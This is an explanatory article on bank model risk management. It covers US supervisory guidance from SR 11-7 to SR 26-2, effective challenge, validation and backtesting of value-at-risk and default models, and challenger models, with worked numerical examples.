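# Effective challenge, challenger models and reverse stress testing in bank model risk management

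## What is a bank model, and what follows when it is wrong?

Model risk management is how banks find and contain the harm their mathematical models can cause. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, price securities that rarely trade, estimate how much a trading portfolio might lose and work out how much capital they need. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on checking such models in 2000. The OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, extended that guidance to a model's whole life, from development to daily use, in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

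Three methods are central to model risk management. In effective challenge, independent experts examine a model and press for changes. A challenger model estimates the same quantity in a different way, and the bank studies the differences between the two results. In reverse stress testing, a bank starts from its own failure and looks for events that could cause it. How well these methods have worked also matters outside finance, because some AI safety researchers propose to prove AI systems safe using a world model, which simulates how a system's actions affect its surroundings.

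### The parts of a model

The current US definition comes from the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal supervisors issued jointly that April to replace the 2011 text. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing.

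The older wording describes the parts of a model more clearly. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) is the version of the 2011 text that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted for the banks it supervises. It divides a model into inputs (data and assumptions), processing (the calculation that turns them into estimates) and reports (which present the estimates in a form managers can use).

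Suppose a bank wants to know how likely a loan applicant is to default within a year. The inputs are the share of income that the applicant spends on debt and the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past two years. The processing is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with weights that the developers estimated from past loans. With invented weights, the applicant's score is

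z = −4 + 3 × (debt share) + 0.8 × (missed payments)

and the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant who spends 40% of income on debt and has missed one payment scores −2, which gives a probability of 11.9%. Without the missed payment it would be 5.7%. The report to the loan officer might show 12% against a cut-off of 10%, with a recommendation to decline. The report to the finance department might show an expected loss. On a $10,000 loan of which the bank would recover 40% after a default, that is 0.119 × $6,000, or about $715.

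The 11.9% depends on a good deal of judgement, although it looks precise. Developers chose which past loans to study, which facts about a borrower to keep and which years to cover. If all the loans date from years of low unemployment, the weights will still reflect those years when the model is used in a recession.

### Value at risk by hand

Traders and their managers rely on value at risk (VaR), a loss that a portfolio is estimated to exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. Large financial firms began to use VaR in the late 1980s, according to *Risk Measurement*, an early introduction to the subject (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996). One of the paper's methods for calculating VaR needs only a pocket calculator.

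Take an American trading desk that holds $10 million of shares and $10 million worth of British pounds. From past prices the developers estimate the standard deviation of each holding's daily change, a measure of how widely the changes spread around their average. It is 1% for the shares, or $100,000, and 0.6% for the pounds, or $60,000. They also estimate the correlation between the two, which runs from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together), at 0.25. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio is then

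√(100,000² + 60,000² + 2 × 0.25 × 100,000 × 60,000) ≈ $128,800.

If daily changes average about zero and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a loss of more than 2.326 standard deviations occurs on 1% of days. The one-day 99% VaR is therefore 2.326 × $128,800, or about $300,000. The desk can expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

The VaRs of the two holdings, calculated separately, add up to $372,000. The combined VaR is lower because large losses on shares often don't coincide with large losses on pounds, and the whole reduction depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the combined VaR would be $363,000. For a longer period, the usual approximation multiplies the one-day VaR by the square root of the number of days, so the ten-day VaR at the original correlation is about $948,000.

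A second method, historical simulation, does not assume a bell curve. Linsmeier and Pearson applied it to a contract to pay $15 million and receive £10 million in 91 days' time. They took the changes in exchange and interest rates on each of the previous 100 business days, calculated how much the contract would have gained or lost from each day's changes, and ranked the results. The fifth-worst was a loss of $97,230, which is the 95% VaR. The bell-curve method gave $86,625 for the same contract, 11% less. The figures differ because the two methods make different assumptions about how prices move, not because either calculation contains a mistake.

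### From an estimate to limits and capital

Such numbers constrain what a bank may do. The US regulation on capital for trading losses, *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (eCFR, 2013), requires a risk-control unit independent of the traders to set limits on positions and monitor them daily. Banks often express these limits in VaR. If the desk above has a limit of $250,000, it must sell about a sixth of its holdings. If the developers instead find reason to lower both standard deviations by a sixth, the desk can keep everything.

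The larger sums are in capital. Capital is funding that a bank does not have to repay, chiefly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. Supervisors set the required amount in proportion to risk-weighted assets, the total of a bank's assets after each is multiplied by a weight for its riskiness. Under the standard US weights, a Treasury bond counts at 0%, a sound first mortgage at 50% and an ordinary company loan at 100%, so a bank with $1 million of each has $1.5 million of risk-weighted assets. The largest US banks also calculate risk-weighted assets using weights from their own models, including estimates of default like the one above.

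The CET1 ratio, as the eCFR defines it, is common equity tier 1 capital (the highest-quality kind) divided by total risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the international minimum at 4.5%, with further buffers on top. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of CET1 capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. If a new model lowers the risk-weighted assets to $90 billion, the ratio rises to 11.1%, though the bank's loans and securities are the same. If its managers were content with 10%, they can now pay $1 billion to shareholders or take on another $10 billion of risk-weighted assets with no new capital.

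VaR is also an input to the same ratio. The market-risk rule requires capital equal to the previous day's ten-day 99% VaR or three times its average over 60 business days, whichever is greater. If the example desk's VaR held steady, the requirement would be about $2.84 million. The bank multiplies this by 12.5 to get risk-weighted assets of about $35.5 million. The rule adds other charges, including one based on a second VaR calculated with data from a year of severe market stress.

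The rule also penalises a bank whose VaR estimates prove too low. Each quarter the bank must backtest its VaR by counting the days among the last 250 on which its trading loss exceeded the one-day estimate. With four or fewer of these exceptions, the multiplier stays at 3; with five it is 3.4, and with ten or more it is 4. Under this formula alone, a bank can still lower its capital requirement by underestimating VaR. If daily results followed a bell curve, a bank that reported half the correct VaR would have about 30 exceptions a year and a multiplier of 4, but its requirement would be only two-thirds of the proper one (0.5 × 4 against 1 × 3). The OCC can impose stronger sanctions by withdrawing approval of the model or demanding more capital.

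A lower risk estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold only when its risk-weighted requirement is higher than its leverage requirement. Leverage requirements set capital against assets regardless of how risky they are, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* describes a growing number of cases in which they exceed the risk-weighted requirements.

US regulators also plan to reduce the role of banks' own models. A March 2026 proposal, summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), would drop the approaches in which the largest banks use internal models for capital. It would also replace VaR in the market-risk rule with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a VaR-style threshold. Schroeder (2026, *Bowman*) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote by the end of the year.

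### Error and misuse

Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused, two faults that need different remedies.

Linsmeier and Pearson give an example of a plain error in historical simulation, where the developer must add up the gains and losses on all holdings for each day before ranking the days. Suppose one holding loses $100 on Monday and gains $90 on Tuesday, while another does the reverse. The portfolio loses $10 on each day, but a developer who ranks each holding separately and then adds the worst results will report a loss of $200. That mistake overstates risk. Using a correlation of 0.25 when the true one is 0.9 understates it, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

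Making a model's output more conservative does not necessarily fix a faulty model. The FDIC warns that picking an extreme point on a distribution may not be conservative if the distribution is wrong. For example, moving the desk from a 99% to a 99.9% VaR would not correct the bad correlation.

A bank can misuse a model that contains no errors. The default model above might predict well for salaried borrowers, the people in its data, and badly for the self-employed, whose incomes vary from year to year. If the bank starts lending to the self-employed and keeps using the model, the fault lies in the decision to extend it to them. The same problem can arise without any decision if customers or markets change while the model stays the same.

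The most a bank can lose is "everything", as Linsmeier and Pearson point out, but VaR is easily misread as that maximum. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $300,000, its loss on the one day in a hundred that exceeds this figure could be $310,000 or $3 million. That difference mattered a great deal in the losses of 2007 and 2008.

Banks therefore supplement VaR with stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a chosen adverse scenario. If shares fell by 20% and the pound by 10%, the example desk would lose $3 million, ten times its VaR. This calculation does not require estimating how likely such a day is. The market-risk rule requires stress tests of trading positions at least quarterly. The Federal Reserve also runs its own test of large banks and ties part of their required capital to the results. On 30 September, it finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting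 requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026).

In an ordinary stress test, the bank chooses events and calculates the losses they would cause, whereas in a reverse stress test it starts with a damaging outcome, such as its own failure, and looks for events that would produce it.

### Who builds, uses and checks a model

Several groups handle a model over its life. Developers design it, choose the data, write the code and document what they did. Users, such as loan officers or a trading desk, make decisions with its results, and their business unit is usually responsible for its performance. People or units that did not build the model validate it, which means checking whether it performs as intended and what its limits are. Risk-control staff organise the validation and, according to the FDIC, should have the authority to restrict the model's use.

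Internal auditors check whether validation took place on time, whether the validators were competent and free to report faults, and whether anyone acted on the findings. They do not repeat the validation itself. The supervisor is a public agency outside the bank. A national bank, for example, needs written approval from its supervisor, the OCC, before it may use an internal model for market-risk capital, and it must promptly notify the OCC of any material change.

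Developers know their model better than anyone, but they also believe its assumptions, so other people need to check it. A developer who thought the bell curve was reasonable when building a VaR model will probably still think so when designing the tests, and the model may then pass because the tests rely on the same wrong assumption. The FDIC treats the developer as an important source of information about a model, but not as an objective or sole judge of its quality.

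Users' practical knowledge helps them notice when a number makes no sense, but they also have money at stake. The head of a desk close to its limit has much more reason to dispute a VaR that looks too high than one that looks too low. The FDIC describes this asymmetry and adds that users tend to examine only the parts of a model that affect their own measured results or pay. After a run of good results, users may also conclude that the model carries little risk, when calm markets may be the main reason for those results.

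An independent validator needs time to learn what the developer already knows. The FDIC therefore accepts that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and does further work. For market-risk models, the law requires independent validation or, failing that, an independent review of the validation process. For models in general, the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies is non-binding. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices that result. Independence only removes a motive to overlook faults. A validator also needs the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed, so supervisors ask for effective challenge and not just independence.

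## What makes a challenge to a model effective?

Effective challenge was the guiding principle of the 2011 US guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Reserve defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. A validator who finds a serious fault but cannot get the model changed has therefore not challenged it effectively. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

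### Incentives, competence and influence

The trading desk from the VaR example shows how a fault can go uncorrected when one of these is missing. Its model assumes a correlation of 0.25 between shares and the pound. If the correct figure is 0.9, the VaR should be $363,000 instead of $300,000, and the desk is taking more risk than its managers believe.

If the validator's bonus depends on the desk's profits, the validator has a reason not to look closely at the correlation, because a higher VaR could force the desk to sell holdings. The validator could avoid finding a problem without lying, simply by testing the model on a calm year. The 2011 guidance therefore calls for validators who did not build the model, do not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. Separate reporting lines can help, but the FDIC treats independence as a means to an end and judges it by actions and outcomes.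 It also recommends linking validators' pay and performance reviews to the quality of their work and how critically they examine models. Without that link, a validator on a fixed salary may have no reason to pass a bad model, but also little reason to spend more time looking for its faults.

Challengers with good motives also need competence. A validator might confirm that the developers entered the formula correctly, check the arithmetic and still approve the model with the wrong correlation in it. Finding the error takes some knowledge of markets, in particular that prices which move separately in ordinary years can fall together in a crisis. The guidance therefore calls for familiarity with the business as well as technical skill. A bank can hire outside experts, but they need time to learn its data and systems, and the bank still needs an employee who can judge their work.

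Suppose the validator does find the error and recommends a correlation of 0.9. The head of the desk objects, senior managers side with the desk because it is profitable, and the model stays as it was. To prevent this, the guidance gives validators explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings. The person they report to needs enough rank to get faults corrected promptly. Senior managers are responsible for ensuring effective challenge, and directors are responsible for keeping model risk within limits they accept.

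In the 2011 text, the OCC and the Federal Reserve suggest testing influence by whether the bank has a record of changing its models, or how it uses them, because of validation. An outsider can check this record, but interpreting it is harder because a bank that rarely changes its models may have good models or weak validators.

### A validation from start to finish

The earlier lending model gave an applicant with a debt share of 40% and one missed payment an 11.9% probability of default, above the bank's cut-off of 10%. A validator would examine the model's inputs, calculations and the reports it produces, going into more depth if the model could do more harm.

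The validator first assesses the model's **conceptual soundness**, meaning the quality of its design. The developers provide documents explaining the theory, data, assumptions and calculations, and the validator considers whether published research and industry practice support them. The validator also compares other approaches and checks that the data represent the bank's actual customers. For example, the validator should notice at this stage if all the past loans went to salaried workers in years of low unemployment. The guidance calls for analysis and testing beyond the document review where necessary.

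**Sensitivity tests.** Next the validator changes the inputs and checks how the output changes. Lowering the applicant's debt share from 40% to 33% reduces the estimated probability to 9.9%, just below the cut-off. An error of seven percentage points in the stated debt share would therefore reverse the decision.

Changing several inputs together can reveal interactions. For someone with a debt share of 40% and no missed payments, the probability is 5.7%. Doubling the debt share adds 11 percentage points, and one missed payment adds 6. Both changes together raise it by 25 points, to 31%. A logistic regression normally behaves this way, but a loan officer who adds the separate effects will underestimate the risk.

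Testing a model with extreme values shows where it stops making sense. For an applicant whose debt payments take up all of their income but who has never missed one, the formula gives a default probability of only 27%, which few lenders would believe. The bank could redesign the formula or refuse to use it when debt payments exceed a certain share of income. A sensitivity test measures how much an assumption affects the model's output, but it cannot establish whether the assumption is true.

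**Outcomes analysis.** After a year, the bank can compare the model's estimates with actual defaults. Suppose it made 1,000 loans, each with an estimated default probability of 8%. The expected number of defaults is 80, and if borrowers default independently of one another, there is only about a 1% chance of more than 100. If 120 borrowers default, the validator has to work out whether the model left out something important, the developers made a mistake or a recession caused many borrowers to default together.

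Whether a model is acceptable may depend on what the bank uses it for. A model that underestimates the probability of default can still rank applicants if the borrowers it rated riskier defaulted more often than those it rated safer. It would be acceptable for choosing between applicants but not for estimating losses. The FDIC recommends several tests because each has its own weaknesses.

Backtesting, as the guidance strictly defines it, needs outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Testing the model on loans held back from the development data is useful but no substitute, because those loans come from the same economic conditions. When a model predicts years ahead, the bank can watch for early signs such as missed first payments while it waits for the full results. For lending models, even the full results will not show whether the applicants the bank turned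 down would have repaid.

**Monitoring.** A model that passed its first validation can deteriorate as customers and markets change. The bank therefore repeats many of the earlier tests, checks that incoming data are still accurate and makes sure that only approved staff can change the code. It may also compare the model with a second one. The 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year and particularly stressed checking models in good times, when loss estimates tend to become too optimistic.

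Loan officers' decisions to overrule the model are also useful evidence. If officers often approve applicants the model would reject, and those applicants repay well, the officers probably know something the model leaves out.

**Findings and restrictions.** The validator reports the model's main limitations, and risk-control staff tell users and senior managers about the problems and the plan for correcting them. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model until it has resolved any significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints. If the design cannot be repaired, the bank should reject the model. The bank might restrict the lending model to salaried applicants and require a second opinion on large loans.

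The guidance also allowed for cases in which a bank could not complete a validation, for instance because it had too little data. The bank then had to record the gap, tell users and senior managers about it and add other controls. Vendor models can also be hard to validate, since the vendor may keep the code secret. The validator then has to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the results with other estimates and tracking the bank's own outcomes.

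### Does a validator look for failure?

Much of this work begins with evidence from the developers, who write the documentation, choose the first tests and present the results. The validator assesses that evidence and adds to it. The stated purpose of validation in the 2011 text is to verify that models perform "as expected", which could lead a validator to stop once the expected behaviour appears.

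Some parts of the text are more adversarial. Validators are supposed to try extreme inputs and find the conditions in which a model becomes unstable. The power to reject a model also lets the bank act on a damaging result. But no passage requires validators to search for the circumstances in which a model would lose the bank the most money, or to report how thoroughly they searched.

The two approaches can reach different conclusions about the same model. A validator might test the lending model on a fresh sample of salaried borrowers, find its predictions accurate and approve it. A validator trying to break the model would look for bad loans it would approve. A self-employed applicant with a debt share of 30% and no missed payments gets an estimated default probability of 4.3%, even if most of their income comes from one customer who is about to leave. Looking for such applicants would expose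 the missing information before the bank lent to them.

One practical reason for the milder approach is that developers know their models best, and validators may learn less from developers they treat as opponents. Another is that every model fails somewhere, so an unlimited search would find many faults that don't affect the bank's decisions. These are good reasons to limit the search to plausible and costly failures, but not to omit it.

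Models that each pass validation can still fail at the same time. If the models for mortgages, credit cards and car loans all use data from the same years of low unemployment, their errors will tend to appear together in a recession. A validator assigned to only one of the models could easily miss the problem. The 2011 guidance told banks to consider whether their models share assumptions, data or methods.

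### How much can a backtest prove?

Market-risk models seem to offer an escape from disputes over judgement, since a bank gets a new result every trading day. Under the Basel backtest, described earlier, supervisors count how often losses exceeded the one-day 99% VaR over about 250 days. A correct model has a 1% chance of such an exception each day, so the expected number is 2.5. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

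P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250−k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days from 250. Adding up the probabilities for five or more exceptions gives 10.8%. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more would therefore reject about one correct model in nine.

If a model's true coverage is 98%, losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days. Such a model averages five exceptions a year, but it will have four or fewer in 43.9% of years. The error rates in the table below come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last column applies them to the example desk, assuming that its gains and losses follow a bell curve.

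| True coverage | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of four or fewer | VaR reported for the desk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | $300,000 |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | $265,000 |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | $242,000 |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | $225,000 |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | $212,000 |

A VaR with 97% coverage instead of 99% is 19% too low. The desk would appear to be within a VaR limit of $250,000 when it should have sold about a sixth of its holdings. The backtest would still raise no concern in about one year out of eight.

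Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the supervisor rejected a model only after seven or more exceptions, the chance of rejecting a correct model would drop to 1.4%, but a model with 98% coverage would pass 76.4% of the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) acknowledged that no single cut-off keeps both errors low. The committee instead created a green zone for up to four exceptions, a yellow zone for five to nine and a red zone for ten or more.

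A green result, meaning four or fewer exceptions, is weak evidence that a model is good. If a validator initially considers 99% and 98% coverage equally likely, a green result should raise their confidence in 99% coverage from 50% to only 67%. Five or more exceptions are more informative and should raise the probability that the model is faulty, with 98% coverage, from 50% to 84%, but a model with 99% coverage could still produce that many by chance.

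More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a supervisor who rejected models with 15 or more exceptions would reject about 8% of correct models and accept about 10% of those with 98% coverage. But collecting that much data takes four years, during which both the bank's model and markets may change.

The committee put the burden of proof on banks in the yellow zone, where supervisors should generally raise the capital multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. Five exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.4, or 13%, which is about the increase needed to turn a 98% VaR into a 99% VaR under a normal distribution. The current Basel text uses multipliers of 1.5 to 2, with almost the same proportional increases. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in the most extraordinary circumstances.

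The bank also has to explain each exception. It may have recorded an overseas office's positions incorrectly, made an arithmetical error or left out a risk. Or it may have been unlucky, or markets may have moved more than the model predicted. The committee was more lenient about unexpected market turbulence because nearly all models can fail to predict it. That leniency gives banks a convenient excuse, since a model that underestimates volatility will also produce days when markets move more than it predicted.

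Even the definition of a loss affects the result. VaR estimates the risk of the positions a bank holds at the end of one day, but the next day's profit or loss also includes new trades and customer fees. Steady fee income can hide trading losses that should count as exceptions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore requires exceptions to be counted twice, once using the bank's actual results and once using the results it would have had if its positions had not changed, and uses the higher count.

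The count doesn't reflect the size of each loss or whether exceptions arrive together. For the example desk, a loss of $310,000 and a loss of $3 million each count as one exception. Five exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly to market changes, while five spread over the year might be chance. The US guidance recommended checking for such clusters, and the Basel Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above the VaR.

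The test does catch large errors, such as a VaR half the correct size, which would put a bank deep in the red zone. The committee accepted the test's limits because it preferred an imperfect rule with penalties to pure judgement or no incentive. Most other bank models provide even less evidence. A model of annual default rates produces one result a year, and a decade of results may include only one recession.

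### What changed in April 2026

The text that replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 is shorter and known as SR 26-2. The table compares the main provisions.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Depends on incentives, competence and influence | Depends on expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Independence | Validators have no stake in the result, and their pay can reward critical review | Validators have enough independence to remain objective |
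| Quality of validation | Depends on how critically the bank reviews models and acts on the findings | Depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review, not on organisational structure |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Tests of limits | Sensitivity analysis and extreme inputs | Neither mentioned |
| Serious faults | Ban, tightly restrict or reject the model | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment may be warranted |
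| Size of bank | No asset threshold in the original; $1 billion in the FDIC's version | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Some provisions tied to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The Federal Reserve has kept effective challenge and now describes it as running from a model's development to its monitoring in use. The new conditions for it closely resemble the old ones, except that independence has replaced incentives. The Federal Reserve no longer recommends rewarding critical work through pay, which leaves less protection against validators who have no stake in a model but also no reason to examine it closely.

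The clause on organisational structure departs less than it may appear to from the 2011 text, under which independence was also judged by actions and outcomes. A separate validation department can still approve everything put in front of it, but structure is easier for an outsider to check than rigour. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the head of trading, but has to read their work closely and understand the model to judge how rigorous they were.

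The loss of the sensitivity and extreme-value tests matters more for finding faults, because those tests were the part of the 2011 text that came closest to a search for failure, and SR 26-2 does not replace them with another kind of search. It mentions other methods, including comparison with actual outcomes and with other models, and measures of interpretability. Banks can still use the older tests, and many probably will.

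Banks also have more say over which models receive close scrutiny. SR 26-2 bases a model's importance on its purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that sets capital for $20 billion of mortgages would need thorough validation, while a bank might only list and monitor one that predicts visits to its branches. This lets validators concentrate on the models that could do the most damage. But if a bank wrongly judges a dangerous model to be unimportant, the model may not get the examination that would expose the mistake.

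Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes other deletions. Boards no longer have specific duties such as approving model policies each year, and banks no longer need contingency plans in case a vendor's model becomes unavailable. The firm links the $30 billion threshold to the OCC's dividing line for supervising community banks. The guidance may still apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

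The joint text states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", while the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the joint text narrows the difference by still allowing action against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices.

An examiner who finds that a bank has never independently validated an important lending model cannot object merely because SR 26-2 recommends doing so. The examiner has to connect the omission to a legal violation or an unsafe practice. In the yellow zone of the Basel backtest, by contrast, the bank has to defend its model. US law still requires independent validation of market-risk models.

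### The agencies' reasons and the critics' replies

The agencies cited their supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling as reasons for the change. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that a practice suited to one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Its bulletin does not estimate what the old approach cost banks or how many faults it uncovered, so it is little help in judging whether the savings are worth the loss of detail.

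Bankers welcomed the new text. In the ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, complained that banks often had to assess AI under guidance written before generative AI existed, which he said caused regulatory uncertainty and made it harder for them to innovate. American Banker's commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues more broadly that the old guidance addressed the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models. A bank that rejects a better lending model because validation takes too long may keep making worse decisions with its old one.

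Much of the criticism concerns AI. Another commentary, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the 2011 text was a poor fit for large language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. Its main concern is AI agents that pass work to one another. The old guidance assigned each model an owner and an independent validator, but in a chain of agents one system's mistake becomes the next system's input, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. The commentary predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge such systems, whatever the scope of SR 26-2.

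It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, classified SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, even though it was labeled guidance. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can overturn them. The classification helps explain why the agencies were so explicit about the status of SR 11-7's successor, though it does not establish how binding SR 11-7 was in day-to-day supervision.

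Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to abandon recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. The senator feared that the policies would obstruct the oversight needed as AI-related risks grow. The same concern applies to model validation, because validators' influence inside a bank depends partly on what managers expect to happen if they ignore a finding.

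Regulators still supervise banks' use of generative AI, even though SR 26-2 leaves it out. By June 2026, they had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need. A separate OCC framework (2026) gives examiners a way to evaluate banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" in areas such as lending, payments and fraud detection. It includes sections on testing, independent challenge and extending model risk management. At least for banks that the OCC supervises, the framework partly addresses the complaint that nothing would replace the old text.

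### Britain and Canada

Supervisors in different countries are taking increasingly different approaches to governing model and AI risk, according to the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026).

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles, SS1/23, in May 2023. They took effect a year later for banks with permission to use internal models for capital. Independent validation is one of the five principles, and the authority expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for model risk management. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final E-23 guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. E-23 applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods.

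An international bank may therefore have to satisfy British or Canadian regulators on points that American regulators have left to its discretion. If it uses the same lending model in all three countries, keeping one demanding validation process may be simpler than running a lighter one for its American business.

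## What can a second model reveal about the first?

A validator who suspects that the trading desk's correlation of 0.25 is too low can compare it with a second estimate straight away. A year of backtesting provides only weak evidence, and even less for a default model. Banks get a second estimate by rebuilding the same model to catch coding mistakes, building a rival from different theory or data, or running a challenger beside the champion on live decisions.

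### Replicas, rivals and live trials

To replicate a model, a second programmer codes it again from the written specification without looking at the original code. The OCC's *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models* (2006), the materials from a workshop for bankers, recommends this for simple models because it is cheap and the two versions should give identical results. Any difference beyond rounding points to a mistake in one of the programs or an ambiguity in the specification.

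Replication tests whether the code matches the specification, so it can't detect a faulty specification. Suppose the developers of the lending model typed 0.08 instead of 0.8 as the weight on missed payments. The model would give the applicant with a debt share of 40% and one missed payment a default probability of 6.2%, and the bank would approve the loan. The replica would give 11.9%, and the validator would soon find the typing error. Now suppose the developers typed 0.8 correctly, but the true weight is 1.2, and their estimate was too low because their past loans came from unusually good years. The model and the replica would both give 11.9%.

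For complex models, the OCC considered replication too expensive and doubted that two teams would ever get identical results. It also had little faith in reading the code. It suggested comparing the model with other models, market prices and actual outcomes, and asking whether a new team could take over the model using only its documentation. Its analysts had a slogan that models should be "perfectly wrong", meaning that a bank can get the inputs and code close to perfect but can't do the same for the predictions.

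A rival model, or benchmark, can expose faults in the first model's specification. The rival might use a different statistical technique, such as a neural network in place of a logistic regression, or rest on a different theory. For example, structural models of company default assume that a firm defaults when its assets are worth less than its debts, while reduced-form models estimate the rate of default directly without explaining its cause. A bank can also buy a rival model from a vendor or compare its own grades with those of a rating agency. Agency ratings are a convenient check, but many investors treated them as a substitute for their own analysis before 2008.

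In a live trial, the bank runs both models on the same stream of customers. In the cautious version, the champion makes every decision and the bank only records what the challenger would have done. But the bank can't find out whether applicants whom only the challenger would approve repay their loans unless it lends to some of them.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. Both models would approve 6,000 of them and reject 2,000, the champion alone would approve 1,000, and the challenger alone would approve another 1,000. Only the applicants on whom the models disagree help the bank choose between them. If the bank uses the challenger for a random tenth of applicants and the champion for the rest, it will make about 100 loans that only the challenger would approve and 900 that only the champion would approve. Say 5 of the 100 default (5%) and 72 of the 900 (8%). This is weak evidence that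 the challenger is better, because a gap that large would appear by chance in more than a quarter of such trials even if the two groups were equally risky. An even split, with 500 loans in each group and the same default rates, would cut that chance to about 5%, but the bank would then be using an unproven model for half of its decisions.

### Reading a disagreement

Two models can give different numbers because they estimate different things. The OCC says that before comparing credit models, a validator has to understand the period each one covers, its definition of default, the borrower characteristics it uses, its statistical method, and whether it estimates the probability of default or the expected loss.

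Suppose a vendor's model gives 21% for the applicant with the 11.9% probability of default. If the vendor's figure covers two years and the bank's covers one, the bank's estimate has to be converted before the two are compared. At a constant yearly rate, the chance of default within two years is 1 − (1 − 0.119)², or 22.4%, so the vendor's model estimates slightly less risk than the bank's, despite its higher figure. A difference in the definition of default, such as 60 days of missed payments instead of 90, can distort the comparison just as badly.

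Matching totals can also hide disagreement about individual borrowers. Two rating systems might each place 10% of borrowers in the riskiest grade but choose largely different people. The OCC therefore recommended a grid with one system's grades along the top and the other's down the side. Borrowers who get the same grade from both systems fall on the diagonal, and the validator studies the rest. If most of the borrowers off the diagonal are self-employed, the validator can next examine how each system rates self-employed people.

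Once the inputs match, the validator needs a rule for which gaps to investigate, preferably set before seeing the results. A very small threshold would waste effort, since two reasonable VaR methods differed by 11% on the currency contract described earlier. One sensible approach is to investigate gaps that would change a decision. A lender with a 10% cut-off would make the same decision whether the estimate was 3% or 4%, but not if one model gave 9% and the other 11%. This approach doesn't work for models that set capital, because every difference has a cost. For those models, the usual size of past gaps is a better guide.

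Past gaps between models are a poor guide in a crisis, however. *Model Risk of Risk Models* found that common risk models give similar readings in calm periods but disagree significantly more when markets are in distress. A threshold based on calm years would then trigger alerts for validators about many models at once. Raising the threshold to avoid these alerts would be a mistake, because the growing disagreement is itself a sign that the risk is poorly understood.

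The validator should not assume that either model is right. It is useful to change one input at a time until the gap between their results closes. Suppose a challenger puts the desk's VaR at $363,000 instead of $300,000. Giving both models the same standard deviations doesn't change the gap, but giving both a correlation of 0.25 removes it. The dispute is then only about the correlation, which people can debate using market history and their knowledge of past crises.

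Averaging the two VaRs is usually wrong. The average here, about $332,000, corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, which neither model's data supports. If the validator can't establish which correlation is right, the bank can hold capital against the higher figure or reduce the position until the choice of correlation matters less.

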